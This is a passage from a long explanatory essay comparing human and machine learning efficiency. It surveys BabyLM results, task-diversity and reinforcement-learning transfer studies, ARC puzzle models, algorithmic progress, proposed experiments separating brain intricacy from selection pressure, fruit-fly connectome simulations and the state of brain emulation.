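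The most common test, BLiMP, consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. The best model in Bazin and colleagues' review scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. People score close to 90% individually and 96% when the judgements of several people are combined.

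A network can learn much of English grammar without trillions of words. But the models get more exposure than the word limits suggest, because they are usually trained on the same text several times. Ten passes through 100 million words amount to a billion words of exposure, about 20 times what a five-year-old has heard. The models also do much worse on constructions that are rare in speech to children. One model trained on 10 million words scored 65% on a test of these constructions, and did barely better than chance on how to form questions. Training on 50 million words didn't improve the results on questions.

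Linguists have long argued that children must be born with expectations specific to language, because they hear too little to work out the rules otherwise. A model that matched children on a child's data without such expectations would be strong evidence against this view. No model has done so, but Bazin and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove the linguists right, because a better general learning method might also close the gap.

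The competition gives that possibility some support. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, report that the most effective entries changed the network's design or its training objective. More computation did not clearly raise scores in either text-only track. When the amount of data is fixed, how a model learns seems to matter more than how much computation it uses. Progress isn't steady, though. In the 100-million-word track, no listed entry beat the best version of the previous year's winner on the overall score.

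Charpentier and colleagues wanted to test models by putting examples in their context, but models trained on so little text couldn't learn reliably that way. This matters more for general problem solving than the grammar scores do. The team cites earlier work in which the internal circuits for this ability appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. On Patel's count, that is 12 to 25 times what a person takes in by adulthood. So the quick learning that Knoche describes, which frozen models rely on for unfamiliar tasks, depends on more text than any child gets, though billions of tokens rather than trillions are enough for a basic form of it.

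### Sight, hearing and the amount of data

Children also see, hear and touch things, and word counts leave all of this out. Knoche estimates that each of the million or so nerve fibres from an eye carries about 10 bits per second. He adds only 20% for the second eye, because both see much the same scene. Over the 2×10⁸ seconds that a child is awake by the age of 12, this comes to

10⁶ fibres × 10 bits per second × 1.2 × 2×10⁸ seconds = 2.4×10¹⁵ bits

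By one estimate, 40 trillion tokens of text contain 1.6×10¹⁴ bits of information. By this measure, the child has received 15 times more data than the machine.

Patel counts the same experience very differently, as tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, which would still leave machines with roughly 100 to 10,000 times more data. The disagreement is mostly about how much of what the eye sends is new. A child who looks at a wall for a minute receives hundreds of millions of bits but learns almost nothing from most of them.

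Comparing blind and sighted people tests whether this much sensory data explains human learning. Byrnes thinks that more than 99% of the sensory data reaching the brain is visual. If so, someone born blind learns from less than a hundredth as much data as a sighted person. By Knoche's count, a sighted person receives 15 times as much data as the machine, so a person born blind would receive less than a sixth as much as the machine. Yet Byrnes and Patel both say that blind people are about as intelligent as anyone else, except at tasks that depend on sight. Byrnes says the same of people who are both deaf and blind.

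This seems to be good evidence against the raw amount of sensory data as the explanation, but weaker evidence against the importance of sensory experience in general. A blind child can still pick things up, drop them, walk around them and ask about them, and may learn through touch many of the same lessons about objects from far less data. Perhaps a small amount of varied experience is enough, and most of what sight adds is repetition.

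The evidence from deafness is harder to interpret. Patel argues that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words and are still fully intelligent. But a deaf child whose family signs can receive language all day, so the total may not be much lower. The essay *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* says that deaf and blind people do much worse on language tasks but often have normal fluid intelligence. If that is right, the amount of language a person takes in matters for skill with language, but much less for solving unfamiliar problems. None of these writers cites measurements for the comparison, so it would be unwise to rely on exact equality.

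Adding pictures hasn't yet helped machines much either. In the third BabyLM Challenge, models that learned from both images and text scored below the text-only ones, though the organisers think the images they supplied may have been part of the problem. Given the evidence from both people and machines, the amount of sensory data probably isn't what makes people efficient learners, which leaves their priors and their learning method as explanations.

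### Choosing and rehearsing

People may learn from less data partly because they choose what to learn about. Suppose a learner has to find a threshold somewhere between 0 and 1, to within one part in a million. If it can ask about any point, it can halve the range each time and finish in 20 questions, whereas it would need roughly a million random examples. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* argues that active learning could in theory explain the entire difference between children and machines, but probably doesn't, because what children choose to look at doesn't seem especially informative.

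People can also learn by planning and imagining. Knoche describes EfficientZero V2, a 2024 program that starts with no knowledge of the games it plays. It learns to predict what its actions will do, uses those predictions to plan, and repeatedly reuses old experience to learn more. After the equivalent of two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, it beat the human score on 15. But it did very badly at some games where rewards are rare, scoring about 100 at *Private Eye*, compared with nearly 70,000 for people.

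A better learning method can match people at some games without human priors, at least when the game gives frequent feedback. When feedback is rare, a player needs some idea of what might be worth trying. This fits the results of Dubey and colleagues, whose players did worst when they couldn't tell which things to explore.

Programs like this use extra computation to learn more from each experience. Computing power could therefore improve data efficiency in a way that the Chinchilla formula doesn't account for, since the formula assumes a fixed way of learning. Byrnes doubts that this makes a fair comparison with people. The game program AlphaZero played 40 million games against itself, and he would still count them all even if it had needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and had played the rest "in its head". People have to stop paying attention to the world while they rehearse something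 in their heads, so they can't fit in millions of extra games.

Byrnes and Knoche still disagree about driving. Patel says that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, and that even counting 16 years of earlier experience, this is at least 1,000 times less data than self-driving cars have needed. Knoche answers that the network in a car has to be small, and that a small network needs more data. Tesla's current hardware has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters.

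Byrnes accepts that the teenager's earlier life should count, but he points out that no known general-purpose algorithm could spend 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. If one existed, he thinks, someone would have used it, since it would be much easier than what the car companies do. Knoche concedes that a few ideas are missing. He gives a 60% chance that a much larger relative of EfficientZero V2, with some more refinements of a familiar kind, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving.

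Even if Knoche is right, two years is several hundred times longer than a teenager's driving lessons, though far less than car companies use now. He is also guessing about a system nobody has built. Byrnes has the stronger argument for now, because he compares learners that have both had a long period of earlier learning, and no machine has yet matched the human learner. But his example doesn't separate the effect of a better learning method from that of a better inherited starting point, since a teenager has both.

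## What happens when machines' training, design or scale is changed separately

Researchers can train the same network on different tasks, or different networks on the same tasks, and see which change helps with a new task. They can't rerun evolution with the same brain and a different way of life. Most of these experiments use small networks and simple problems, so they are better at showing that a factor matters than how much of the gap between humans and machines it explains.

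### One network, more kinds of task

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained a small transformer to work out hidden rules from examples. Each rule turns eight numbers into one:

*y* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₈*x*₈ + noise

Each set of eight weights *w* defines one task. The network receives up to 16 examples of a task in its context and must predict each *y* from the examples before it. Its parameters don't change during the test, so it can learn a new task only from those examples.

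Two strategies work in training. The network can memorise the weights of every training task and answer using the ones that best fit the examples. This is the best possible strategy on the training tasks, but it does badly on new ones. The network can also estimate the weights from the examples, which works for any task of this kind. The team could calculate each strategy's predictions, so they could tell which one the network had learned.

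"Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression" varied the number of training tasks but kept the same network and the same total of 128 million training sequences. With up to 64 tasks, the network memorised them and did badly on new ones. With 32,768 tasks, it did about as well on new ones as the best possible method. Since only the variety of tasks changed, it must explain the difference.

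The team then gave the network two and four times as many sequences without adding tasks. Above a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, the extra data made the network better at new tasks, but below it, the data generally made the network memorise more. Training on more data took more computation, so using more computing power on a narrow set of tasks can make a learner less general.

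The result also bears on Ngo's worry that training will produce narrow solutions. Even above the threshold, memorising would have given a lower training loss, but training produced the general method. The number of tasks required grew only from roughly 16,000 to 65,000 as the rules went from eight numbers to 32, although the range of possible rules grows exponentially. This favours easy paths, at least in a toy problem. But every "new" task was a weighted sum, so the network never had to identify the kind of problem. Raventós and colleagues also note that it is unclear how to count the tasks in a body of text.

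A person who learns a new verb can immediately understand what it means to do it twice, but ordinary neural networks were often bad at recombining known parts in this way. In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a standard transformer on a long series of small made-up languages. Word meanings changed from one language to the next, so memorising a language didn't help. The network then interpreted new combinations of words about as well as people did, and much better than the same kind of network with ordinary training. It still failed on sentences longer or more deeply nested than those in its training.

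### Whether practice for rewards transfers

Language models also practise tasks for rewards, and developers want practice on some tasks to help with others. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it does with 400 environments, programs that each generate endless problems of one type and check the answers. In one, the model has to sort a list, and in another, solve a Sudoku. The team set aside 50 environments for testing and trained copies of four language models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of the others. Each larger set contained the smaller ones, and the rest of the training was identical.

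All four models did better on the unfamiliar problem types after practising in more environments. Even a single environment can supply unlimited problems, so a shortage of them can't explain the weaker results with fewer environments. This is the best evidence here that variety of rewarded practice matters in itself. However, the same people designed the training and test environments, so the new problems may have had much in common with the old ones.

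The team's larger test is harder to interpret. They took a model that had stopped improving after more than 20,000 processor-hours of practice on 136,000 problems. Another 1,100 hours with all 400 environments raised its average score on six benchmarks by 3.37 percentage points, while 3,600 more hours on the original problems raised it by only 0.49. The environments added variety, but each one also made its problems harder once the model got 90% of them right. In a separate experiment, this feature also improved results, so variety can't account for all of the 3.37 points.

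Several other studies report transfer. *REASONING GYM* (2025) finds that practice on some puzzles improves performance on others in the same category, and *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) finds that training in several environments helps models in new ones. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compares training on 25,000 real programming problems with training on 20,000 artificial ones from four environments. The artificial problems led to better scores in mathematics, which neither set was meant to teach. The sets differed in both source and variety, so the comparison can't show which of these mattered. *EnvFactory* (2026) reports that models got better at using software tools as the number of environments rose, but its training combined rewards with examples to imitate, and either could have produced the gain.

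Other experiments found little transfer, or harm. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 published models with their versions from before reward training. On average, the models had gained 2.87 points in the fields they practised and lost 3.19 points in others. One programming model gained 30 points in its own field and lost 23 elsewhere.

Those 18 models differed in size, data and training method, so the team also ran a controlled experiment. They trained three copies of one small model with the same settings, each on 40,000 problems. The first copy was trained on mathematics, the second on programming, and the third on questions that depend more on knowledge and judgement. Training on either mathematics or programming improved performance in the other, but not in subjects such as law, finance and medicine. Training on the third kind of question improved performance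 in mathematics and programming, but the gains didn't carry over reliably from one such subject to another.

These results make it less likely that practice in mathematics and programming alone will produce general ability. They don't contradict the benefits of variety, because each copy practised in only one field. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) also reports that reward training in one environment often makes a model worse in others. How much worse depends on the environment, apparently in part because of the planning it requires.

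Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) raise a more serious challenge in *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, where they found that more variety in training sometimes makes a model worse. They built 200 environments that show the model pictures, then trained on more types of environment while keeping total computation fixed. Performance rose and fell as they added types. Some loss isn't surprising, since the model got less practice on each type.

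But the team also found that tasks can interfere with one another. They made two versions of the same environments, one with pictures and one with text descriptions of the pictures. They compared models that were each trained on a single environment with one model trained on all of them.

| Version | Average of specialists | One model for all | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 70.4 | 69.5 | 1.3% |
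| Pictures | 48.4 | 43.2 | 10.7% |

The rules of the tasks were the same in both versions, so the pictures must have made training on a mix of tasks more harmful to performance. With pictures, parameter changes that would help on one task more often hurt performance on another. The team then chose 30 environments that together exercised a wide range of abilities and conflicted less, and training on these could give better results than training on all 200. This supports Ngo's reply to his critics that having many tasks doesn't guarantee having the right ones.

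Whether variety helps can also depend on how a system learns. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) let a general-purpose robot model practise on growing numbers of tasks. In one method, the model learned to copy its own successful attempts. Other methods added a critic, a second network that predicts how much reward an action will eventually bring. As the number of tasks grew, the methods with a critic produced much larger gains than copying did on tasks the robot had never practised.

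The tasks were the same, so what the robot learned depended on its learning machinery as well as on what earned a reward. That gives the intricacy explanation some support, although a critic is much simpler than anything in a brain. Variety also helped, most of all when the tasks required different methods.

### Different designs on the same data

ARC-1, an older benchmark, uses static puzzles instead of the games in ARC-AGI-3. Each puzzle shows two to four pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver must apply it to a new grid. Many researchers had converted the grids to text for language models, but *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (Hu, Cy and colleagues, 2025) treated them as pictures.

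A network with only 18 million parameters was trained from scratch on 400 puzzles, with extra examples of each. For every new puzzle, it was trained for about another 70 seconds on the examples provided and on flipped, rotated and recoloured copies of them. With two guesses per puzzle, the network solved 54.5%. A combination of several networks solved 60.4%, about the same as the human average of 60.2%, though the best human result is 98%. DeepSeek R1, a language model with 671 billion parameters, solved 15.8%.

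So a network can beat one about 37,000 times its size, which is hard to reconcile with the view that only scale matters. But the two networks differed in training as well as design, because the small one was trained only on this kind of puzzle. Some larger language models also outscored it, and even the combined networks solved only 11.1% of the harder ARC-2 puzzles.

Changes within the small network are more informative. A plain transformer solved 26.8% of the puzzles, and adding assumptions about pictures improved its score without making the network larger. Giving it each cell's position in two dimensions instead of one raised the score to 43.0%. Processing small patches that can contain several cells raised it to 45.4%. Placing the puzzles at random positions during training raised it to 48.3%, and enlarging them by random amounts raised it to 54.5%.

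The gain from each assumption depends on the order in which the assumptions are added. When the team removed two-dimensional positions from the finished network, the score fell by only 3.5 points, so the other assumptions must have provided some of the same benefit. Positions and patches are built into the network's design, while the team supplied other assumptions through the training data, by moving and enlarging the puzzles. A useful assumption can therefore come from design or training, and its usefulness doesn't show which of the two a brain relies on.

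The team also compared transformers with convolutional networks on the same puzzles.

| Design | Parameters | FLOP per pass | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 6 million | 10 billion | 44.4% |
| Transformer | 18 million | 28 billion | 54.5% |
| Transformer | 66 million | 99 billion | 53.0% |
| Convolutional | 7 million | 18 billion | 42.8% |
| Convolutional | 17 million | 33 billion | 47.5% |
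| Convolutional | 55 million | 87 billion | 48.3% |

At the middle size, the transformer scored 7 points higher with slightly less computation. The smallest networks differed by only 1.6 points, so the effect of design depended on size.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus with Vision Transformers* that data can't always make up for a poor design. A standard vision transformer failed on most ARC puzzles even when it trained on a million examples of each one. After changes that helped it represent two-dimensional positions and objects, it solved nearly every test example for more than half of the puzzles. However, each network learned only one puzzle, so the experiment shows what a design can represent but not how well it handles new puzzles.

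### Where progress in design came from

The record of design changes is much longer for language models. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that better algorithms reduced the computation needed to train a language model of a given quality by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed algorithmic changes from small networks to try to find out which were responsible.

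Most individual changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together, all the tested changes made a small modern transformer 7.9 times as efficient as a small LSTM, the design that transformers replaced. Multiplying their separate effects would have predicted a factor of 21.7, so the effects overlapped.

The transformer's advantage grew with scale. To reach an easy level of accuracy at predicting text, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a transformer, but to reach a harder one it needed 29 times as much. The team projected this trend to 1.3×10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. They estimated a 352-fold gain from replacing LSTMs with early transformers, 3.7-fold from the better balance between network size and data that DeepMind found with Chinchilla, and 2.6-fold from everything else:

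352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

These rounded factors come close to the team's total of 3,360. Better data, smaller innovations or errors in the projection could explain the remaining factor of 6.5 between that total and the earlier estimate.

Design and computing power each increased the other's effect, so neither accounts for a fixed share of the progress. Switching from LSTMs to transformers would have brought only a modest gain with little computing power, and much of the later growth in computing power would have been wasted on LSTMs.

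The result also doesn't support the brain's kind of intricacy as an explanation. The most valuable change in the study, replacing LSTMs with transformers, made networks less like a brain in at least one respect. An LSTM reads one token at a time and carries a memory forward through recurrent connections, which the cortex also has. A transformer drops these connections and repeats a simpler block.

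Gundlach and colleagues projected far beyond the networks they tested, which had no more than 29 million parameters. LSTMs might also do better with as much tuning as transformers have received. The team measured accuracy at predicting text, not success on unfamiliar problems. They also didn't vary the training data, which Patel considers the main source of recent progress.

In 2025, Spyridon Chavlis and Panayiota Poirazi tested networks whose units have branches like the dendrites of brain cells, with each branch receiving only some of the inputs. On several sets of images, these networks matched or beat ordinary ones while using far fewer adjustable parameters, and they were less likely to memorise their training examples. This is relevant evidence for the intricacy explanation, but the networks were sorting images into categories they had trained on, so it doesn't show that dendrites would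 help a machine learn a new kind of task. Convolutional networks also already get some of the same benefit by connecting each unit to a small part of the picture.

### More computation with the same training

The ARC comparison also tested the effect of network size alone. Increasing the transformer from 6 to 18 million parameters raised its score by 10.1 points, but increasing it further to 66 million lowered the score by 1.5 points, despite using 3.5 times as much computation. The largest network did better on the training puzzles, so it had enough capacity but was learning details that didn't carry over to new puzzles.

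Raventós and colleagues similarly found a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 training tasks for their larger network, and between 2,048 and 4,096 for a smaller one. With 8,000 tasks, only the smaller network would be past its threshold. A bigger network may therefore need more varied training before its size helps with new tasks, though large networks still learn more when data are plentiful and varied.

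More computation can also help after training. The ARC network solved 35.9% of puzzles when it processed each one once and submitted one answer. It solved 49.8% when it processed 510 versions of each puzzle, moved and resized at random, and submitted the most common answer. Its parameters and the number of answers submitted stayed the same, so the 13.9-point gain came from using more computation on each puzzle.

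Even here, the benefit of extra computation depended on a prior, the researchers' knowledge that moving or enlarging a puzzle doesn't change its rule. Processing the identical picture 510 times would have given the same answer every time.

Language models can also spend more computation on a problem by writing out longer reasoning. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that moving from conventional models to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in training computation. But developers also train reasoning models differently, so this figure combines the effects of training and longer reasoning.

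### Whether people's advantage grows with difficulty

The mathematician Timothy Gowers suggested in 2025 that trained mathematicians search for proofs more cleverly than current AI systems do. A machine might be faster on easy problems but fall behind on hard ones, because its search grows more quickly as problems get harder. If he is right, a faster computer would help only up to a point, and machines would need a better way to search, which could come from better design or better training.

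Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, tested the idea on 50 problems from a website where solvers usually need both a mathematical insight and a computer program. They used 3,840 attempts by AI systems. For people, they took an average of the five fastest solution times for each problem. For each AI system, they divided all the tokens it wrote, including those in failed attempts, by the number of correct answers. They then fitted the relationship

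machine effort = *a* × (human time)ᵇ

The exponent *b* was below 1 for 20 of the 25 systems. A value above 1 would mean that machines fall further behind as problems get harder. For GPT-5.4, *b* was 0.64, so a problem that took people ten times as long needed about 4.4 times as many tokens (10^0.64). The five exceptions were all models inside a larger program that organised their work, and most of those estimates were very uncertain.

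This counts against Gowers's suggestion, but only on problems that the machines could solve, because the fit left out any problem on which a system succeeded less than half the time. When Holmes and Schmitt moved that cut-off to 25% or 75%, *b* stayed below 1 for the three strongest models, but no version of the fit can include problems that a model never solved. Although people's advantage in effort didn't grow with difficulty, their advantage in success may have, because the machines' chance of success fell on harder problems. For GPT-5.4, the fitted chance halved with every 4.07 hours of human time, which would leave about 13% at 12 hours.

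The low value of *b* could also have less interesting causes. Machines write code very quickly, and harder problems may take people longer partly because they involve more programming. Models may also waste effort on easy problems. Suppose a model always uses 20,000 tokens for checking, plus 1,000 tokens for every minute a person would need. A 10-minute problem then takes 30,000 tokens and a 100-minute problem takes 120,000, four times as many. This gives *b* = log₁₀(4), or about 0.6, even though the tokens not used for checking grow in proportion to human time. The human times are also imperfect, since they are counted from when the website published a problem, and taking the five fastest people selects those who happened to do well.

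In the same data, the length of problem that the best model could solve half the time rose from 0.09 to 4.28 hours of human time in less than a year, a 47-fold increase. Companies may change a model's size, design, training data and rewards between releases, as well as how long it runs before answering, so comparing successive commercial models reveals little about what caused the increase. The same applies to the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores.

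When researchers put GPT-5 inside a program that organised its work, the corresponding length rose from 0.56 to 1.44 hours. New training can't explain this gain, because the model's parameters hadn't changed. But better organisation and more computation could each explain it, because such programs can break problems into parts, retry failed attempts and use tools.

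## Which tests would separate intricacy from selection pressure

Researchers could separate intricacy from selection pressure with an experiment that varies the two factors separately and together. They would build two designs of AI system. The simple one would repeat a single block of arithmetic and use one learning rule, as a typical language model does. The brain-like one would have several kinds of unit, dendrites, loops and more than one learning rule. To vary selection pressure, they would train half the systems of each design on a narrow range of tasks and half on a wide range.

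All the systems would get the same amount of computation and data, so those with varied training would get fewer examples of each task. The researchers would train many copies of each combination from different random starting points to keep chance from deciding the result. They would then test every copy on kinds of problem that none had seen in training, without stating the goal, and record how many problems it solved and how many actions it took.

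Inbuilt rewards could count as either design or training, so researchers would first have to decide which, or run the experiment both ways. They should also leave human writing out of at least one version, so that simple networks can't learn from what human brains have produced.

| What explains the gap | Simple, narrow | Simple, varied | Brain-like, narrow | Brain-like, varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
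| Computing power alone | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Intricacy alone | Low | Low | High | High |
| Selection pressure alone | Low | High | Low | High |
| Either factor is enough | Low | High | High | High |
| Both factors are necessary | Low | Low | Low | High |

Large differences between the columns would refute even the fairer version of the claim that computing power alone explains the gap. If varied training made no difference to either design, that would count against selection pressure. The intricacy explanation would be weakened if the brain-like systems did no better than the simple ones with either kind of training, though its defenders could reply that the researchers had copied the wrong parts of the brain. That reply wouldn't work if simple systems with varied training matched people.

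If every system did badly, the cause could be too little computation, so the researchers would need to repeat the experiment with several computing budgets. If simple systems with narrow training caught up with the best systems once they had 100 times as much computation, extra computation could make up for both simple design and narrow training, as many people who stress computing power believe.

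### Dividing the credit

People often want to know what share of the gap each factor explains. Even a perfect experiment might not give a single answer. Suppose the systems got these scores out of 100:

| | Narrow training | Varied training |
|---|---|---|
| Simple design | 20 | 50 |
| Brain-like design | 30 | 90 |

The two changes together add 70 points. If the researchers change the design first, intricacy adds 10 points (from 20 to 30) and varied training adds the other 60. If they change the training first, varied training adds 30 points (from 20 to 50) and intricacy adds the other 40. The same scores can therefore be used to attribute a seventh of the improvement to intricacy or more than half of it, depending on the order of the changes.

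The order matters because 30 of the 70 points appear only when both changes are present:

90 − 20 − 10 − 30 = 30

One way to get a single figure is to average over the two orders:

intricacy: (10 + 40) / 2 = 25

selection pressure: (30 + 60) / 2 = 45

Game theorists call this average the Shapley value and use it to divide what partners earn together. It treats the factors alike and gives each half of the 30 points that required both, so the shares add up to the full 70 points. This equal split is a reasonable convention rather than an experimental result.

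In the example, a brain-like design adds 10 points for systems with narrow training and 40 for those with varied training, so the 25-point average also doesn't predict the gain for either group. Current language models have a simple design and varied training, so if these were real scores, a developer deciding whether to copy the brain would need the 40-point figure.

Each explanation's share of the gap also depends on the measuring scale. In the example, a brain-like design multiplies the score by 1.5 with narrow training and by 1.8 with varied training, so the order in which design and training are changed hardly matters when gains are measured as ratios. The shares also depend on how much the compared options differ. If the "narrow" systems had trained on 1,000 kinds of task instead of one, varied training would probably have added less, and selection pressure would have looked less important.

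### Evolving networks of a fixed size

In Ngo's thought experiment, every animal species has as many neurons as people have. A computer version could let populations of networks evolve in different simulated worlds, with the same number of units and the same computation per lifetime in each. Some worlds might reward solitary foraging, while others might reward teaching or tool use. The details of the selection pressure would matter little if general problem solving appeared in most of the worlds, and a lot if it appeared in only a few.

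This would not yet separate the two explanations, because the networks' structure would evolve along with their abilities. Researchers could run each world twice, first letting evolution change only the strengths of connections, then letting it also add new kinds of unit and new learning rules. If the second run produced much better problem solvers, the extra structure would explain the improvement.

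Researchers could also swap the designs between worlds. They would take a design that evolved in the teaching world and train new copies, with nothing already learned, in the foraging world. If these copies handled unfamiliar problems better than the foragers' own design did, the advantage would come from the design's structure. If any design did equally well after being trained in the teaching world, the advantage would come from the training.

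Ngo has also suggested that the limited capacity of DNA might have kept animals from settling on narrow solutions. Limiting the length of the simulated genome in half of the runs would test this.

The main difficulty is the amount of computation needed to simulate evolution. The 5×10²⁶ FLOP used to train Grok 4 would be enough for only 500 human lifetimes at Carlsmith's best guess for the brain's computing power, far too few for evolution to make much progress. At 10⁴ FLOP/s, a roundworm that lives for three weeks needs about 1.8×10¹⁰ FLOP, so the same amount of computation would be enough for nearly 3×10¹⁶ worms, not counting what is needed to simulate their bodies and surroundings. But a worm-sized brain may be too small for general ability under any selection pressure, in which case we would learn very little from a failure to evolve it.

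### Taking a fly's brain apart

Another approach is to start from real wiring and remove or scramble parts of it. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) built a network of 172,433 simple simulated neurons from a map of one female fruit fly's brain and nerve cord. They took the neurons' settings from an earlier model and did not train the network. They connected it to a simulated body and released it in nine arenas with 32 odour sources behind walls.

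| Version of the fly | Average number of sources reached, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Original wiring | 30.25 |
| Connections shuffled | 5.80 |
| Mushroom body removed | 3.45 |
| Random walk | 2.20 |

The mushroom body is a part of the fly's brain important for learning about smells. The shuffled network kept the number of connections each neuron had and whether each connection was excitatory or inhibitory, and changed only which neurons were joined. The two networks had the same size and training, so the original wiring must account for the difference.

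However, the wiring contributed fairly little. The team handwrote the rule that steered the fly by comparing the odour on its left and right. The network supplied a single number that determined whether the fly approached or avoided the smell. When the team fixed that number near its normal value in a smaller test with three sources, flies without a mushroom body reached all three, and flies with shuffled wiring reached 2.55 on average. Flies also evolved to find food by smell, so the experiment doesn't show that their wiring helps with unfamiliar problems.

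The study is more useful as a model of how to remove mechanisms carefully. Minnick and colleagues also removed 4,608 random neurons, as many as the mushroom body contains, and the flies still reached 2.55 of the three sources on average. So the damage from removing the mushroom body came from what its neurons do, not their number. Removing the 1% of neurons with the most synapses stopped the flies from reaching any source, but it also nearly stopped their legs from moving. Without measuring leg movement, the team could have mistaken paralysis for a loss of the ability to navigate.

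In a test of learning, they weakened certain synapses in the mushroom body whenever the fly smelled an odour together with a simulated punishment signal. Afterwards, none of 20 flies went to the odour. But the same thing happened when the punishment came without the odour, so the flies hadn't learned to connect the two. About two thirds of the cells that represent odours were active all the time in the model, whereas in a real fly a given odour activates only 5 to 10% of them. When the team reduced the strength of one class of synapse to 15% of its original value, the flies avoided the odour only if it had come with the punishment, so learning the connection depended on synapse strength, which the wiring map doesn't record.

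When a model connects a nervous system's wiring to a body through a trained network, good behaviour is not evidence that the wiring produced it. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill (2026) describes how his team connected a roundworm's wiring to a simulated fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate between them. The fly walked very realistically even though worms have no legs, so the trained network was evidently responsible for the walking.

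A version of the crossed experiment could avoid this by giving several networks the same training and translator. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) used a fly's wiring as the design for a network that controls walking. Researchers could train such a network, a shuffled copy and an ordinary network of equal size on tasks flies perform, such as walking or tracking smells, and on unrelated tasks that no fly faces. If the network with the real wiring learned faster only on the fly tasks, its intricacy would look like a collection of inborn skills. An advantage on the unrelated tasks would be much better evidence that intricacy contributes to general ability.

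Page proposes a similar test for functions instead of wiring. If his six operations are separate, it should be possible to disrupt any one without stopping the others. Engineers could also add such functions one at a time to a plain network. If the network then did as well as a brain-like one, that would support his view that functions matter more than neural design.

### Copying whole brains

A copy of a human brain would allow much stronger tests, because researchers could simplify it step by step and see when it stopped solving unfamiliar problems. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which reproduces what a brain does by any means, from an emulation, which does so by reproducing the causes inside the brain at some chosen level of detail. Only an emulation would help here, because a simulation could produce the same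 behavior through different causes.

Claims about emulating flies have gone beyond what researchers have shown. In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems said it had connected an emulation of a fly's brain to a simulated body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the brain model, which covered more than 125,000 neurons, came from a 2024 paper, and that Eon hadn't released the new part, the connection to the body. Cuarto Poder's *Un experimento revolucionario* reports that the brain scan didn't include the real motor neurons and that the model's synapses can't change. The simulated fly therefore can't form long-term memories, so it is unsuitable for testing how brains learn.

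By September, hobbyists were posting videos of virtual flies playing computer games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most didn't run the full loop from sensation to movement. The creator of one admitted that it was overtrained on a single piece of music and failed on others. Mineault therefore thinks that nobody has uploaded a fly.

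For mice, the largest achievement is a simulation of the whole cortex on the Fugaku supercomputer. The University of Electro-Communications (2025) describes it as having almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions. Each neuron is modelled in detail, with many compartments. But GeekWire reports that the team built the simulation from databases of cell types and connections, not from a map of one animal's synapses. The Allen Institute, which took part, shows it in a resting state. The simulation shows that computers can run a model of this size, but not that the model can do anything a mouse does.

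No such map of a mouse brain exists. The largest piece reconstructed in detail is the MICrONS project's cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain, and current projects aim for 2 to 3%. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and checking the reconstruction by hand another $7–21 billion. Better software is reducing the cost of checking, perhaps dramatically, but Eon's plan to emulate a mouse within two years still looks very optimistic.

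Human brains are much further from being mapped. Zanichelli and colleagues put the largest mapped sample at about 0.00007% of the brain, with only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons fully checked. Images of a whole human brain would take up at least 2 zettabytes, or 2 billion terabytes. Even a complete map wouldn't show how strongly each synapse acts, how each neuron responds or how chemical signals change both. Researchers would need recordings of brain activity to work these out, and nobody has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. In mice, the record is about a million neurons, roughly 1% of the brain, at two images per second, too slow to see individual spikes.

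Computing power is no longer the main obstacle. Tangermann reports in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* that a German team has shown that the JUPITER supercomputer can run a network of 20 billion neurons, the team's count for the human cortex. The physicist Thomas Nowotny says that a simulation the size of a brain still does not simulate the brain. The Allen Institute expects that emulating a human brain is "likely a few decades away".

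Even a perfect brain emulation would be more useful for refuting the intricacy explanation than for confirming it. If researchers could replace all the cell types with one, remove the dendrites and still have a good problem solver, those features would be unnecessary. If the simplified emulation failed, that would be weaker evidence that machines need the features, just as a bird's need for feathers is weak evidence that planes need them. Researchers would also need to emulate a newborn brain, since an adult brain could solve problems using what it had already learned.

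### What stands in the way

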